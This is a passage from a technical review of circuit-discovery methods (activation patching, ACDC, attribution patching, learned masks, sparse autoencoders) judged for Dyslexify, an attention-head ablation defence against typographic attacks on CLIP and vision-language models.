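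Wang and colleagues found a circuit that reached 87% of the whole model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads reached about 97%, but random tests easily showed that it was incomplete. The fuller circuit passed those tests but is still incomplete in the worst case, because a greedy search found subsets K for which circuit and model differed by as much as 87% of the model's original performance.

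Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three of the strictest tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two, one passed only the test for minimality, and two passed none. Removing 20% of the connections made little difference in two circuits.

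The Mary-and-John circuit was among those that failed the minimality test, although Wang and colleagues had found that every head in it mattered. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, so their test counts a backup as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could ablate other heads first, which can reveal a backup's effect.

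### Faithfulness and completeness in CLIP

Testing whether Dyslexify's circuit in ViT-B is faithful would require ablating the other 136 heads and checking whether the model still answers with the written word. Hufe and colleagues did not run this test. A failure would not count against the defence, because ablating a set of heads can stop a behaviour that those heads cannot produce alone. For example, if head P passes the word to head Q, ablating Q stops the attack, but keeping only Q would not reproduce it because Q would never receive the word.

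Completeness matters more to a defender, because heads missing from the set may still carry information about the word. A simple check is to take K to be the whole circuit. Removing K leaves the circuit with no heads, so if the circuit was complete, the ablated model should no longer respond to the word.

The blurring experiment by Hufe and colleagues allows a rough version of this check. If an ablated model no longer responded to the word, blurring the word as well would make little difference. Blurring raised the ablated model's accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images by 1.0 points in ViT-B, 1.9 in ViT-bigG, 2.1 in ViT-L, 4.7 in ViT-H and 9.7 in ViT-g. The heads selected in ViT-g therefore don't account for a substantial part of the attack's effect. The word's remaining effect may be larger than these differences, because the text detector can miss words and the blur can hide part of the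 object.

The circuit in ViT-B is not complete either, since the ablated model can still read some words. The components that still carry information about those words apparently have too little effect to change many answers about objects.

This kind of redundancy also occurs in vision–language models. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the heads that carry information from the image to the text in ten such models as they named the main object in a picture. In one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score.

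Kim and colleagues therefore ablated groups of heads and estimated each head's contribution by regression, following Shah and colleagues. They then counted how many of the top heads they had to keep to preserve 80% of the score, and how many they had to ablate to bring it below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. A few heads were enough to produce the answer, but many others could produce it without them. When they chose heads by attention weight or single-head effect instead, they needed more heads to reach either target.

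### The removal check

Because Dyslexify goes through the ranking once and never removes a head from its set, a later addition can make an earlier one redundant. For example, heads U and V might each pass part of the written word to head W, which writes it to the cls token.

| Heads ablated | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| U | 58% |
| V | 58% |
| U and V | 70% |
| W | 70% |
| U and W | 70% |
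| U, V and W | 70% |

If the ranking is U, W, V, the search adds U for a gain of 8 points and W for another 12, then skips V. U is now redundant, because ablating W alone also gives 70%. Restoring U would not reduce robustness and might recover some clean accuracy.

A leave-one-out check would find this. It has three steps:

1. Restore each ablated head in turn, with the others still ablated, and measure attacked and clean accuracy.
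2. Find the head whose return lowers attacked accuracy least. If the fall is below a chosen tolerance and clean accuracy stays within the budget, restore that head permanently.
3. Repeat until no head qualifies.

The first round of the check needs one test per selected head, always fewer than the search made. If the check restored every head, it would take 36 tests for the eight heads in ViT-B and 435 for the 29 in ViT-L. Hufe and colleagues do not report such a check, so some of the heads they selected may be unnecessary.

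The tolerance matters because the search accepts any gain above zero, even one due to chance. Shi and colleagues offer a way to set it. They add random connections to a circuit, remove them again, and record how much the performance changes. Removing a real member of the circuit should change performance more than removing most of these additions. For Dyslexify, one could repeatedly ablate a random extra head along with the selected ones, then restore it and measure the change in accuracy. This would show the change to expect from an irrelevant head. The check should also use new images, because the heads were chosen for their effect on the original ones.

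A set can pass the check and still not be the smallest possible. If the ranking in the example is U, V, W, the search adds U and V and then skips W. Restoring either U or V lowers attacked accuracy from 70% to 58%, so neither can be removed from the set, but ablating W alone would achieve the same result.

It is also possible that restoring any single head does harm but restoring some pair does not. Testing every subset of the eight heads in ViT-B would settle this, but the 29 heads in ViT-L have about 537 million subsets, too many to test. Proving that no smaller set from anywhere in ViT-B works would require testing about 230 billion sets of up to seven heads, and finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general.

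### Random sets of heads

A selected set should also do better than a random set of the same size. Otherwise, the benefit might come from disturbing the model in general. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran this control on the heads they chose with the Clarity Score. For each model, they suppressed 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers in the same way. The table gives the percentage-point changes in accuracy on attacked and clean ImageNet-100 images.

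| Model | Attacked, Clarity Score | Attacked, random average | Attacked, best random set | Clean, Clarity Score | Clean, random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

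The random sets varied widely in their effects, and one lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy by 62 points. On ViT-H, every random set lowered clean accuracy by at least 1.5 points, so none would have stayed within Dyslexify's accuracy budget.

The Clarity Score selection beat all 20 random sets on every model. A selection no better than random would do this about 5% of the time on one model and almost never on all five. But on ViT-bigG, the Clarity Score's margin was only 0.2 points, or about ten images out of 5,000. The Text Attribution Score did much better on that model, gaining 18.0 points while losing 0.6 points of clean accuracy.

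Some random sets gave a sizeable defence, perhaps because they included several of the selected heads. The late layers of ViT-B have only a few dozen heads to draw from, so some overlap is likely.

This control tested Liu and colleagues' selection, not Dyslexify's, which comes from a different ranking and can include heads from earlier layers. Hufe and colleagues report no random control. Random sets would be a weak comparison for Dyslexify, because its search keeps only heads whose ablation raises accuracy under attack. A harder test would run the same search on a shuffled list of heads. If the resulting defence were equally good, its success would be due to the search rather than the Typographic Attention Score.

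### What the heads carry

Even a set that passes all these tests might not do what its name suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined the evidence that researchers use to assign a role to an attention head, using three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Quirke distinguishes four findings:

- Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
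- A simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output repairs the damage.
- Moving that output into a different prompt carries the behaviour with it.

Quirke found five heads in a Qwen model that mattered for adding and subtracting times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it. So far, the head looked like part of a circuit for time arithmetic.

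Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. But copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. None of the fully tested heads transferred an operation cleanly. This doesn't rule out such heads, because the method's successful control experiments covered only simpler situations.

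For Dyslexify, the evidence resembles the first two findings. Ablation and attention reweighting show that the heads contribute to the attack, and probes can read the word from the cls token soon after the highest-scoring heads. A transfer test would record the selected heads' outputs on a photograph with "pizza" written on it and insert them while the model processes the same photograph without the word. If the heads carry the word, the model should predict "pizza". Outputs recorded with a different word should make it predict that word, and outputs from an equal number of other heads should have little effect.

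### Tests in vision–language models

Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify in vision–language models, but Liu and colleagues tested their own selections of heads in seven of them in July 2026. They zeroed the selected heads at every position, as in their clean-image tests, but used questions about images with misleading text. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the five Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 models and by at most 0.2 points in the two InternVL3.5 models.

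The November paper repeated the test with heads chosen from sparse dictionaries. For Gemma-3 12B, it also included one random set with the same number of heads in each layer. Each level has 3,166 questions.

| Model | Heads ablated | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | none | 50.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | selected | 51.7% | 49.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | random | 51.8% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
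| Qwen3-VL 8B | none | 74.2% | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | selected | 76.3% | 73.2% | 66.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | none | 63.9% | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | selected | 63.8% | 60.8% | 50.0% |

On Gemma-3, removing random heads worked as well as removing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. Removing the selected heads worked better only on the hard questions, by 28 answers. The small gain on the other questions therefore doesn't seem to depend on which heads the method removes, although a single random set is weak evidence either way. Liu and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their selection is better than a random one in these models. They report no random comparison for Qwen3-VL, which showed the largest gain.

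The selected heads were active in InternVL3.5, even though muting them had no effect. The gate that mutes a head only when its output is unusually large muted about 1.8 of the nine heads per image, and accuracy still did not change. These heads evidently respond to text but have little influence on the answers.

### Published results and reruns

If the selected heads form a well-defined circuit, repeating the search should find roughly the same heads. The table extends the earlier comparison on Disentangling to all five models and to both reruns by Liu and colleagues.

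| Model | Unmodified, original paper | Unmodified, July paper | Dyslexify, original paper | Dyslexify, July rerun | Dyslexify, November rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 53.9% | 52.2% | 85.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| ViT-L | 50.6% | 51.7% | 60.6% | 68.9% | 60.6% |
| ViT-H | 45.6% | 46.1% | 72.2% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| ViT-g | 57.8% | 58.3% | 67.2% | 75.6% | 64.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 48.3% | 48.3% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

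The largest gap, on ViT-H, amounts to 33 photographs. The two reruns also differ by 8 points on ViT-L and 11 on ViT-g. On the larger RTA-100 dataset, the reruns of ViT-H were only 2.2 points below the original.

The differences in accuracy do not establish that each search found different heads. The unmodified models' scores in the original and July papers differed by at most three photographs, so the test images are probably not the main cause. But the July rerun calculated the attention scores from a small sample of ImageNet instead of 10,000 Unsplash photographs, and Liu and colleagues warn that the original paper followed a different evaluation protocol. The reruns may also have suppressed the heads differently. Any of these changes could affect accuracy, some even if the heads were identical.

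Comparing the lists of selected heads would answer the question, but none of the three papers includes them. Hufe and colleagues say that a smaller sample of images gives nearly identical circuits, but don't report the overlap. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 24 heads that share 18 would have an index of 18/30, or 0.6.

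Liu and colleagues tested the stability of their method by training the dictionaries for ViT-B three times with different random seeds, and each run selected the same heads. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, the selections from two training runs differed by at most one head on each set of questions. In InternVL3.5, the Jaccard index fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model has no localised circuit, which would also explain why ablation had no effect. These tests varied the training run but not the images, so they do not show whether the method would select the same heads with new data.

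### Stability and uniqueness in other research

Research on language models gives reason to expect some instability when the data change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined a popular method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. It drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. An earlier study had found that the method's circuits differ significantly between such samples. A modified method made the circuits more stable, but prompts built from different sentence templates still activated different circuits.

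The problem also affects image models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing a concept's example images with equally valid ones can substantially change the discovered circuit. Dyslexify could therefore select different heads when searching with printed words than with handwritten notes.

The circuit found also depends on the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis of one task in GPT-2 Small, using only options from published implementations. On its measure of instability, the discovered circuits scored 0.27 and random circuits of the same size scored 0.42. The discovered circuits therefore contained real information about the model, but they still varied considerably with the analysis.

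A search can give unstable results without having failed, because a model may have several valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B wrote the same answer at the same time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness as the existence of two different circuits that each have task accuracy within a tolerance ε of the full model's. The strong form also requires the two circuits to overlap very little.

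A similar definition for Dyslexify would depend on whether two different sets of heads can give the same robustness within the same accuracy budget. Running the search on several fresh samples of images and comparing the heads and accuracies would help answer this. If the sets differed but worked equally well, a defender could use any of them, but none should be called *the* typographic circuit.

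## Other ways of localising a behaviour

Dyslexify looks for heads whose removal weakens a behaviour. Most other methods look for components that are enough to produce the behaviour, which can give a different set of heads. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Dyslexify combines observation and intervention, ranking heads by their attention and then ablating them. Its main alternatives also intervene, but they usually replace a component's output with a realistic value instead of zero, and they rarely measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

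### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component had on a paired input. For a typographic attack, a natural pair is a photograph with "pizza" written on it and the same photograph without the word. The user also needs a number to measure, such as the score of the written word minus the score of the object. Call this m(x) for the attacked picture x and m(x′) for the clean picture x′. One can then patch a head h in either direction:

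removal effect = m(x) − m(x with h's output from x′)

insertion effect = m(x′ with h's output from x) − m(x′)

Removal, often called noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the head. Insertion, often called denoising, tests whether the head's output is enough to cause the behaviour. P and Q show how much the choice between the two tests matters, both when the heads are redundant, as in the earlier example, and when they work in series. Suppose the written word raises m by 4.

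| Arrangement | Head | Removal effect | Insertion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head can carry the word | P | 0 | 4 |
| Either head can carry the word | Q | 0 | 4 |
| P tells Q where to look | P | 4 | 0 |
| P tells Q where to look | Q | 4 | 4 |

If heads P and Q are redundant, only insertion reveals them. If they work in series, inserting P's output into the run on the clean picture has no effect, because the picture has no word at the place where P directs Q. Inserting Q's recorded output has the full effect, because that output already contains the word.

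Ranking heads by their insertion effects would put P and Q near the top of Dyslexify's list, but the search would still skip both because it tests heads with a form of removal.

The problem also occurs in real models, such as GPT-2 Small, which has name-mover heads and backups for them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured a removal effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which suggests that the backups matter more. When they repeated the test with some later components held at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

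Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. To patch the connection from P to Q, one replaces P's term in the sum that Q reads from the residual stream and leaves that term unchanged everywhere else. This can show whether P influences the cls token directly or through its effect on Q.

Activation patching takes one run of the model per component, and path patching takes one per connection. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. ViT-B has the same layout, so it has the same number.

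### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this kind of testing with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries to delete every incoming connection in turn, replacing what the connection carries with the value from a paired input. If H is the network that remains, the rule is:

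delete the connection if D(H without it) − D(H) < τ

D measures how far the reduced network's predictions are from the original network's. Conmy and colleagues usually use KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The threshold τ determines the circuit's size.

In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five component types in the known circuit.

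ACDC and Dyslexify's search are both greedy, so their results can depend on the order in which they consider components. Conmy and colleagues saw this in a small two-layer model, where going through the heads of each layer in ascending order gave better circuits than their usual descending order.

However, Dyslexify's budget caps the total loss of accuracy, whereas ACDC limits only the increase in D from each deletion. ACDC compares each reduced network with the one just before it and accepts the deletion if D rises by less than τ. Since D starts at zero, n deletions can raise it to almost nτ.

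The more important difference is that ACDC deletes whatever a behaviour does not need, while Dyslexify ablates heads that a vulnerability depends on. An invented model with four heads shows how much the results can differ. For simplicity, ACDC here tests whole heads, measures only the score of the written word and uses a threshold of 1. It visits the heads from 4 to 1, while Dyslexify visits them from 1 to 4 with an accuracy budget of one percentage point.

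| Head | Role | Fall in the word's score in ACDC's test | ACDC | Attack gain in Dyslexify's test | Clean loss | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds writing and guides head 2 | 4 | keep | 15 points | 0.2 points | ablate |
| 2 | copies the word | 4 | keep | 0 | not needed | skip |
| 3 | copies both the word and the object | 2 | keep | 5 points | 3.2 points | end the search |
| 4 | copies the object | 0 | delete | not tested | not tested | never reached |

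ACDC returns heads 1, 2 and 3, through which the word reaches the output. Dyslexify returns only head 1. Each result is correct for its method's purpose, but ablating the whole ACDC circuit would reduce clean accuracy by far more than the budget allows. If ACDC used KL divergence over all the labels, it might also keep head 4, because the object's score also affects the predictions.

ACDC can also miss redundant heads. Conmy and colleagues built a small model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested from the circuit and kept the other, so a defender who ablated only that circuit would not stop the behaviour.

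ACDC also tends to miss heads that oppose a behaviour. On the task with Mary and John, it missed heads that lower the correct name's score unless τ was very small. Dyslexify should leave such heads in place, since ablating a head that suppresses the written word would make attacks more effective.

The choice of replacement value can matter as much as the algorithm. When it used zeros as replacements, ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits in two small models that researchers had compiled from known programs, but it did badly with values from other inputs. Zeros did worse in a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation, giving a circuit with 177 connections and a KL divergence of 3.35, compared with 98 connections and 0.67 for values from paired inputs.

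Testing every connection is slow. Dyslexify's search on ViT-B took at least 42 seconds per test, so testing 32,491 connections at that speed would take about sixteen days. In practice, ACDC uses much less data than Dyslexify's search. Conmy and colleagues used only 40 text sequences for one task.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once. For a connection from component u to component v, its score is

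(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original input, z′ᵤ is its output on the paired input, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to that change. Michel and colleagues' importance score applies the same idea to whole heads, with zero in place of z′ᵤ. EAP needs two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradients. The user then keeps the connections with the largest scores.

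*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering three known circuits, even though EAP's scores were poor estimates of the exact effects. In the model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. EAP evidently separates important connections from unimportant ones without measuring either accurately. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

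A gradient describes only very small changes, so EAP can miss a connection whose effect appears only after a large one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed this with EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), which averages gradients over several blends of the two inputs. They found that five blends were enough.

For example, suppose that an activation a is 5 on the original input and 0 on the paired one, and that the loss is max(0, 2.5 − a). Patching raises the loss from 0 to 2.5. The loss is flat at a = 5, so EAP scores the connection 0. If the five blends give a the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the change in a, −5, to get a score of 2.0.

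Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, measuring faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model in which every connection carries the paired value. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task. The gap was largest when the model had to match a verb to its subject, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. On the task with Mary and John, however, exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at around 0.6.

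Later work confirms that plain EAP can be unreliable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of a model's connections on the same kind of data used to find them. EAP-IG circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 and never scored below 0.3. EAP circuits scored below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases, and four of these were no better than a fully ablated model. The EAP-IG variant that gave more stable circuits in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* did not make them consistently more faithful.

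The main advantage of gradients is speed, which matters little for ranking CLIP's heads because ViT-B has only 144 of them and a user can measure each one exactly. Gradients become useful for finer units, such as individual neurons or the connections between heads. They also score each unit separately, so they have the same trouble with redundant heads as activation patching.

### Learning all the choices together

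A learned mask gives each component or connection a number α between 0 and 1 and adjusts all these numbers at once by gradient descent. A connection with mask α carries

α × original value + (1 − α) × value from the paired input

Training usually minimises

difference from the original model's predictions + λ × sum of all α

The first term preserves the behaviour and the second closes as many connections as possible. At the end, the method rounds each α to 0 or 1. Voita and colleagues used an early version in 2019, learning a mask for each head of a language model to find the heads that could be removed. Kadem and Zheng describe this work in their review.

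Masks can account for redundancy, but this depends on where training starts. Suppose that the goal is to stop a written word from reaching the output, and that either P or Q can carry it. With partly open masks, the amount that gets through might be

1 − (1 − α_P)(1 − α_Q)

The slope with respect to α_P is 1 − α_Q. If Q is fully open, the slope is zero and does not push training to close P. If Q is half open, the slope is 0.5, and training can close both. A method that starts with partly open masks, or closes random groups of heads during training, can find pairs that a one-at-a-time search misses.

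*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies masks to every connection. The method found small, faithful circuits and worked on CodeLlama-13B, though running it on that model took 32 H100 graphics processors. EAP is faster on small datasets, and the paper suggests running it first to narrow the set of candidate connections. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of connections, which makes them hard to interpret.

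Most masks need paired inputs, which can be hard to make. *IBCircuit* (2026) avoids them with a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It beat ACDC and EAP at selecting connections on two standard GPT-2 tasks, but had difficulty keeping circuits faithful when they had to be extremely small.

Another difficulty is choosing λ, because each value gives a circuit of a different size and requires new training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. At every step, their method draws a random number k and sets

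αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is the component's score, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is whatever value makes the masks add up to k. Since k varies throughout training, the scores must put the components in an order that works for small circuits as well as large ones.

One could adapt a mask to Dyslexify's task by minimising

loss on attacked images + μ × max(0, rise in loss on clean images − tolerance)

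where μ sets how heavily to penalise damage beyond the tolerance. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's gates had a similar limit on damage, but no term for the weakness itself. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training would have to use a smoother loss. The user would therefore still need to measure clean accuracy after rounding the masks.

The method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, JuntaLearner, is closer to Dyslexify because it looks for components whose removal stops a behaviour. It gives every head a score, then repeats three steps:

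1. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favouring heads with high scores.
2. Patch all the heads in each set with values from a paired input and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.
3. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the sets more effective.

Training begins with large sets of heads, which can contain both a head and its backup, and gradually moves to smaller ones. This worked better than training on single heads throughout on all three language models tested. Holding later components at their original values worsened the results on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the selected heads more specific to the task but reduced the effect of removing them.

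### Features instead of heads

A head can have more than one role, as head 3 did in the invented model, and ablation removes all of them together. Feature-level methods try to separate these roles. A sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the dictionaries that Liu and colleagues used to rank heads, approximates an internal vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, ideally with one recognisable meaning, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given input. Ablating feature i means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the vector.

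In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder. Only about 10% to 15% of the features could reliably steer the model's output, a share similar to that of neurons. But the autoencoders have many more features than the model has neurons, so they provided thousands more ways to steer it. Suppressing selected features made CLIP more robust to typographic attacks, with the best results in the middle layers. This is more precise than removing whole heads, but it requires a trained autoencoder and adds computation whenever the model runs.

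A transcoder is similar, except that it takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it describes what the block does as well as what the vector contains. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a language model processes one prompt. The method fixes each head's attention weights at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate. Because the weights are fixed, the graph does not show why a head attended where it did. This is a serious gap for typographic attacks, in which the cls token's attention to the written word is a central step.

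It is unclear whether trained features are better units than the ones a model already has. *MIB* tests how well methods can find an intermediate quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The tester swaps the contents of the supposed location between two sums and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors. The best method learned its directions with supervision, from examples of how the answer should change.

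*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using neurons directly and scores them with RelP, which modifies how gradients pass through the network. RelP also worked well for connections between whole heads and MLP blocks.

### Splitting CLIP's output into head contributions

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt's decomposition needs neither paired inputs nor ablation to show what each head writes directly to CLIP's summary of an image. It approximates the image's vector as

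Σ (over layers, heads and patches) P aⱼ W xⱼ + contributions from MLP blocks and the starting state

As before, aⱼ W xⱼ is what a head takes from patch j, and P is the projection into the space that images and text share. Multiplying a head's term by the vector for "pizza" gives the amount that head directly adds to the "pizza" score.

Gandelsman and colleagues used another greedy procedure to describe what a head does. From a large pool of phrases, it chooses the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the output and repeats. They used these descriptions to find heads that specialise in locations. Ablating these heads made CLIP less likely to judge the type of bird in a photograph by the background.

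One could rank heads for Dyslexify by how much each directly adds to the written word's score minus the object's. Unlike the Typographic Attention Score, this would measure what the heads pass on. But it would undervalue heads that affect the output through later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues found that most of the direct contribution comes from the last four layers, but the head that Dyslexify ranks first in ViT-B is earlier, in layer 6.

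### Comparisons on shared benchmarks

The main track of *MIB* measures the faithfulness of circuits, which is how well they reproduce a language model's behaviour. Each method provides circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. One summary score, CMD, is the average distance between their faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. The table compares methods on the task with Mary and John, which *MIB* calls IOI, and on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

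| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient estimates for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also measures each connection separately, and the effect of patching several connections together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

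Methods that select whole components did poorly, but the scoring puts them at a disadvantage. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections, which quickly makes the circuit large. The result is therefore weak evidence against using these methods when a defender can only switch whole heads on or off.

A 2025 competition improved on these scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised CPR, another summary score, from 1.85 to 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better.

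Another team changed how a circuit is built from EAP-IG's scores. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. They also replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which chooses the connections together. The resulting circuits had very good CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 they scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Resampling would be easy to add to Dyslexify. The search could ablate a head only if its attack gain were positive in most resamples of the images, which would exclude heads whose gain is positive only by chance.

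In September 2026, Arora and colleagues' learned ranking took first place on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that exactly reproduced the model at every size would score about 1, so this result is less impressive than it looks. A much higher score means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose it. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this and for giving large circuits too much weight. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25, just because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the network to all of it.

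In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Arora and colleagues' circuits with JuntaLearner's on twelve combinations of model and task. Arora and colleagues' circuits had the higher CPR, but their average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. The same circuits can therefore look excellent or poor depending on whether the score penalises them for exceeding the original model.

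### Reproducing a behaviour and removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiment is more useful for judging a defence. It covers five tasks in each of three language models. Besides faithfulness, it measures two properties of the top-ranked heads:

- **Kill** is how much of the behaviour disappears when these heads carry values from a paired input.
- **Net** is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage that the same patching does to the model's other tasks.

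The averages below give extra weight to small sets of heads. Higher is better, and a negative net score means patching harms other tasks more than the target.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Worst net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
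| Arora and colleagues' learned ranking | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Arora and colleagues' ranking is almost the best at reproducing a behaviour but clearly worse at removing one without harming others, which makes sense because they trained it to preserve behaviour. EAP-IG, the best method in the original *MIB* comparison, comes last here on all three averages. Its top heads on Qwen3 were often the same across tasks, so removing them damaged general abilities.

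Exact patching of single heads does nearly as well as JuntaLearner, even though it ignores interactions between heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner did better and was faster, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, against 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching. Measuring each head exactly is therefore a sensible alternative to ranking by attention for a CLIP encoder with a few hundred heads.

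The results in the table come from ranking heads by signed effect, which puts heads that oppose the behaviour last. Ranking by absolute effect instead lowered exact patching's average kill score from 0.64 to 0.56. A method that explains a behaviour should include the heads that oppose it, but a defender should not ablate them.

The net score resembles an accuracy budget, but it allows a high kill score to offset damage. A set of heads with a kill score of 0.9 and average damage of 0.3 has the same net score, 0.6, as one with a kill score of 0.6 and no damage. Dyslexify would reject the first set if the damage exceeded its budget, however well the defence worked. The net score also covers several other tasks, while Dyslexify's budget covers only one.

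### What faithfulness can miss

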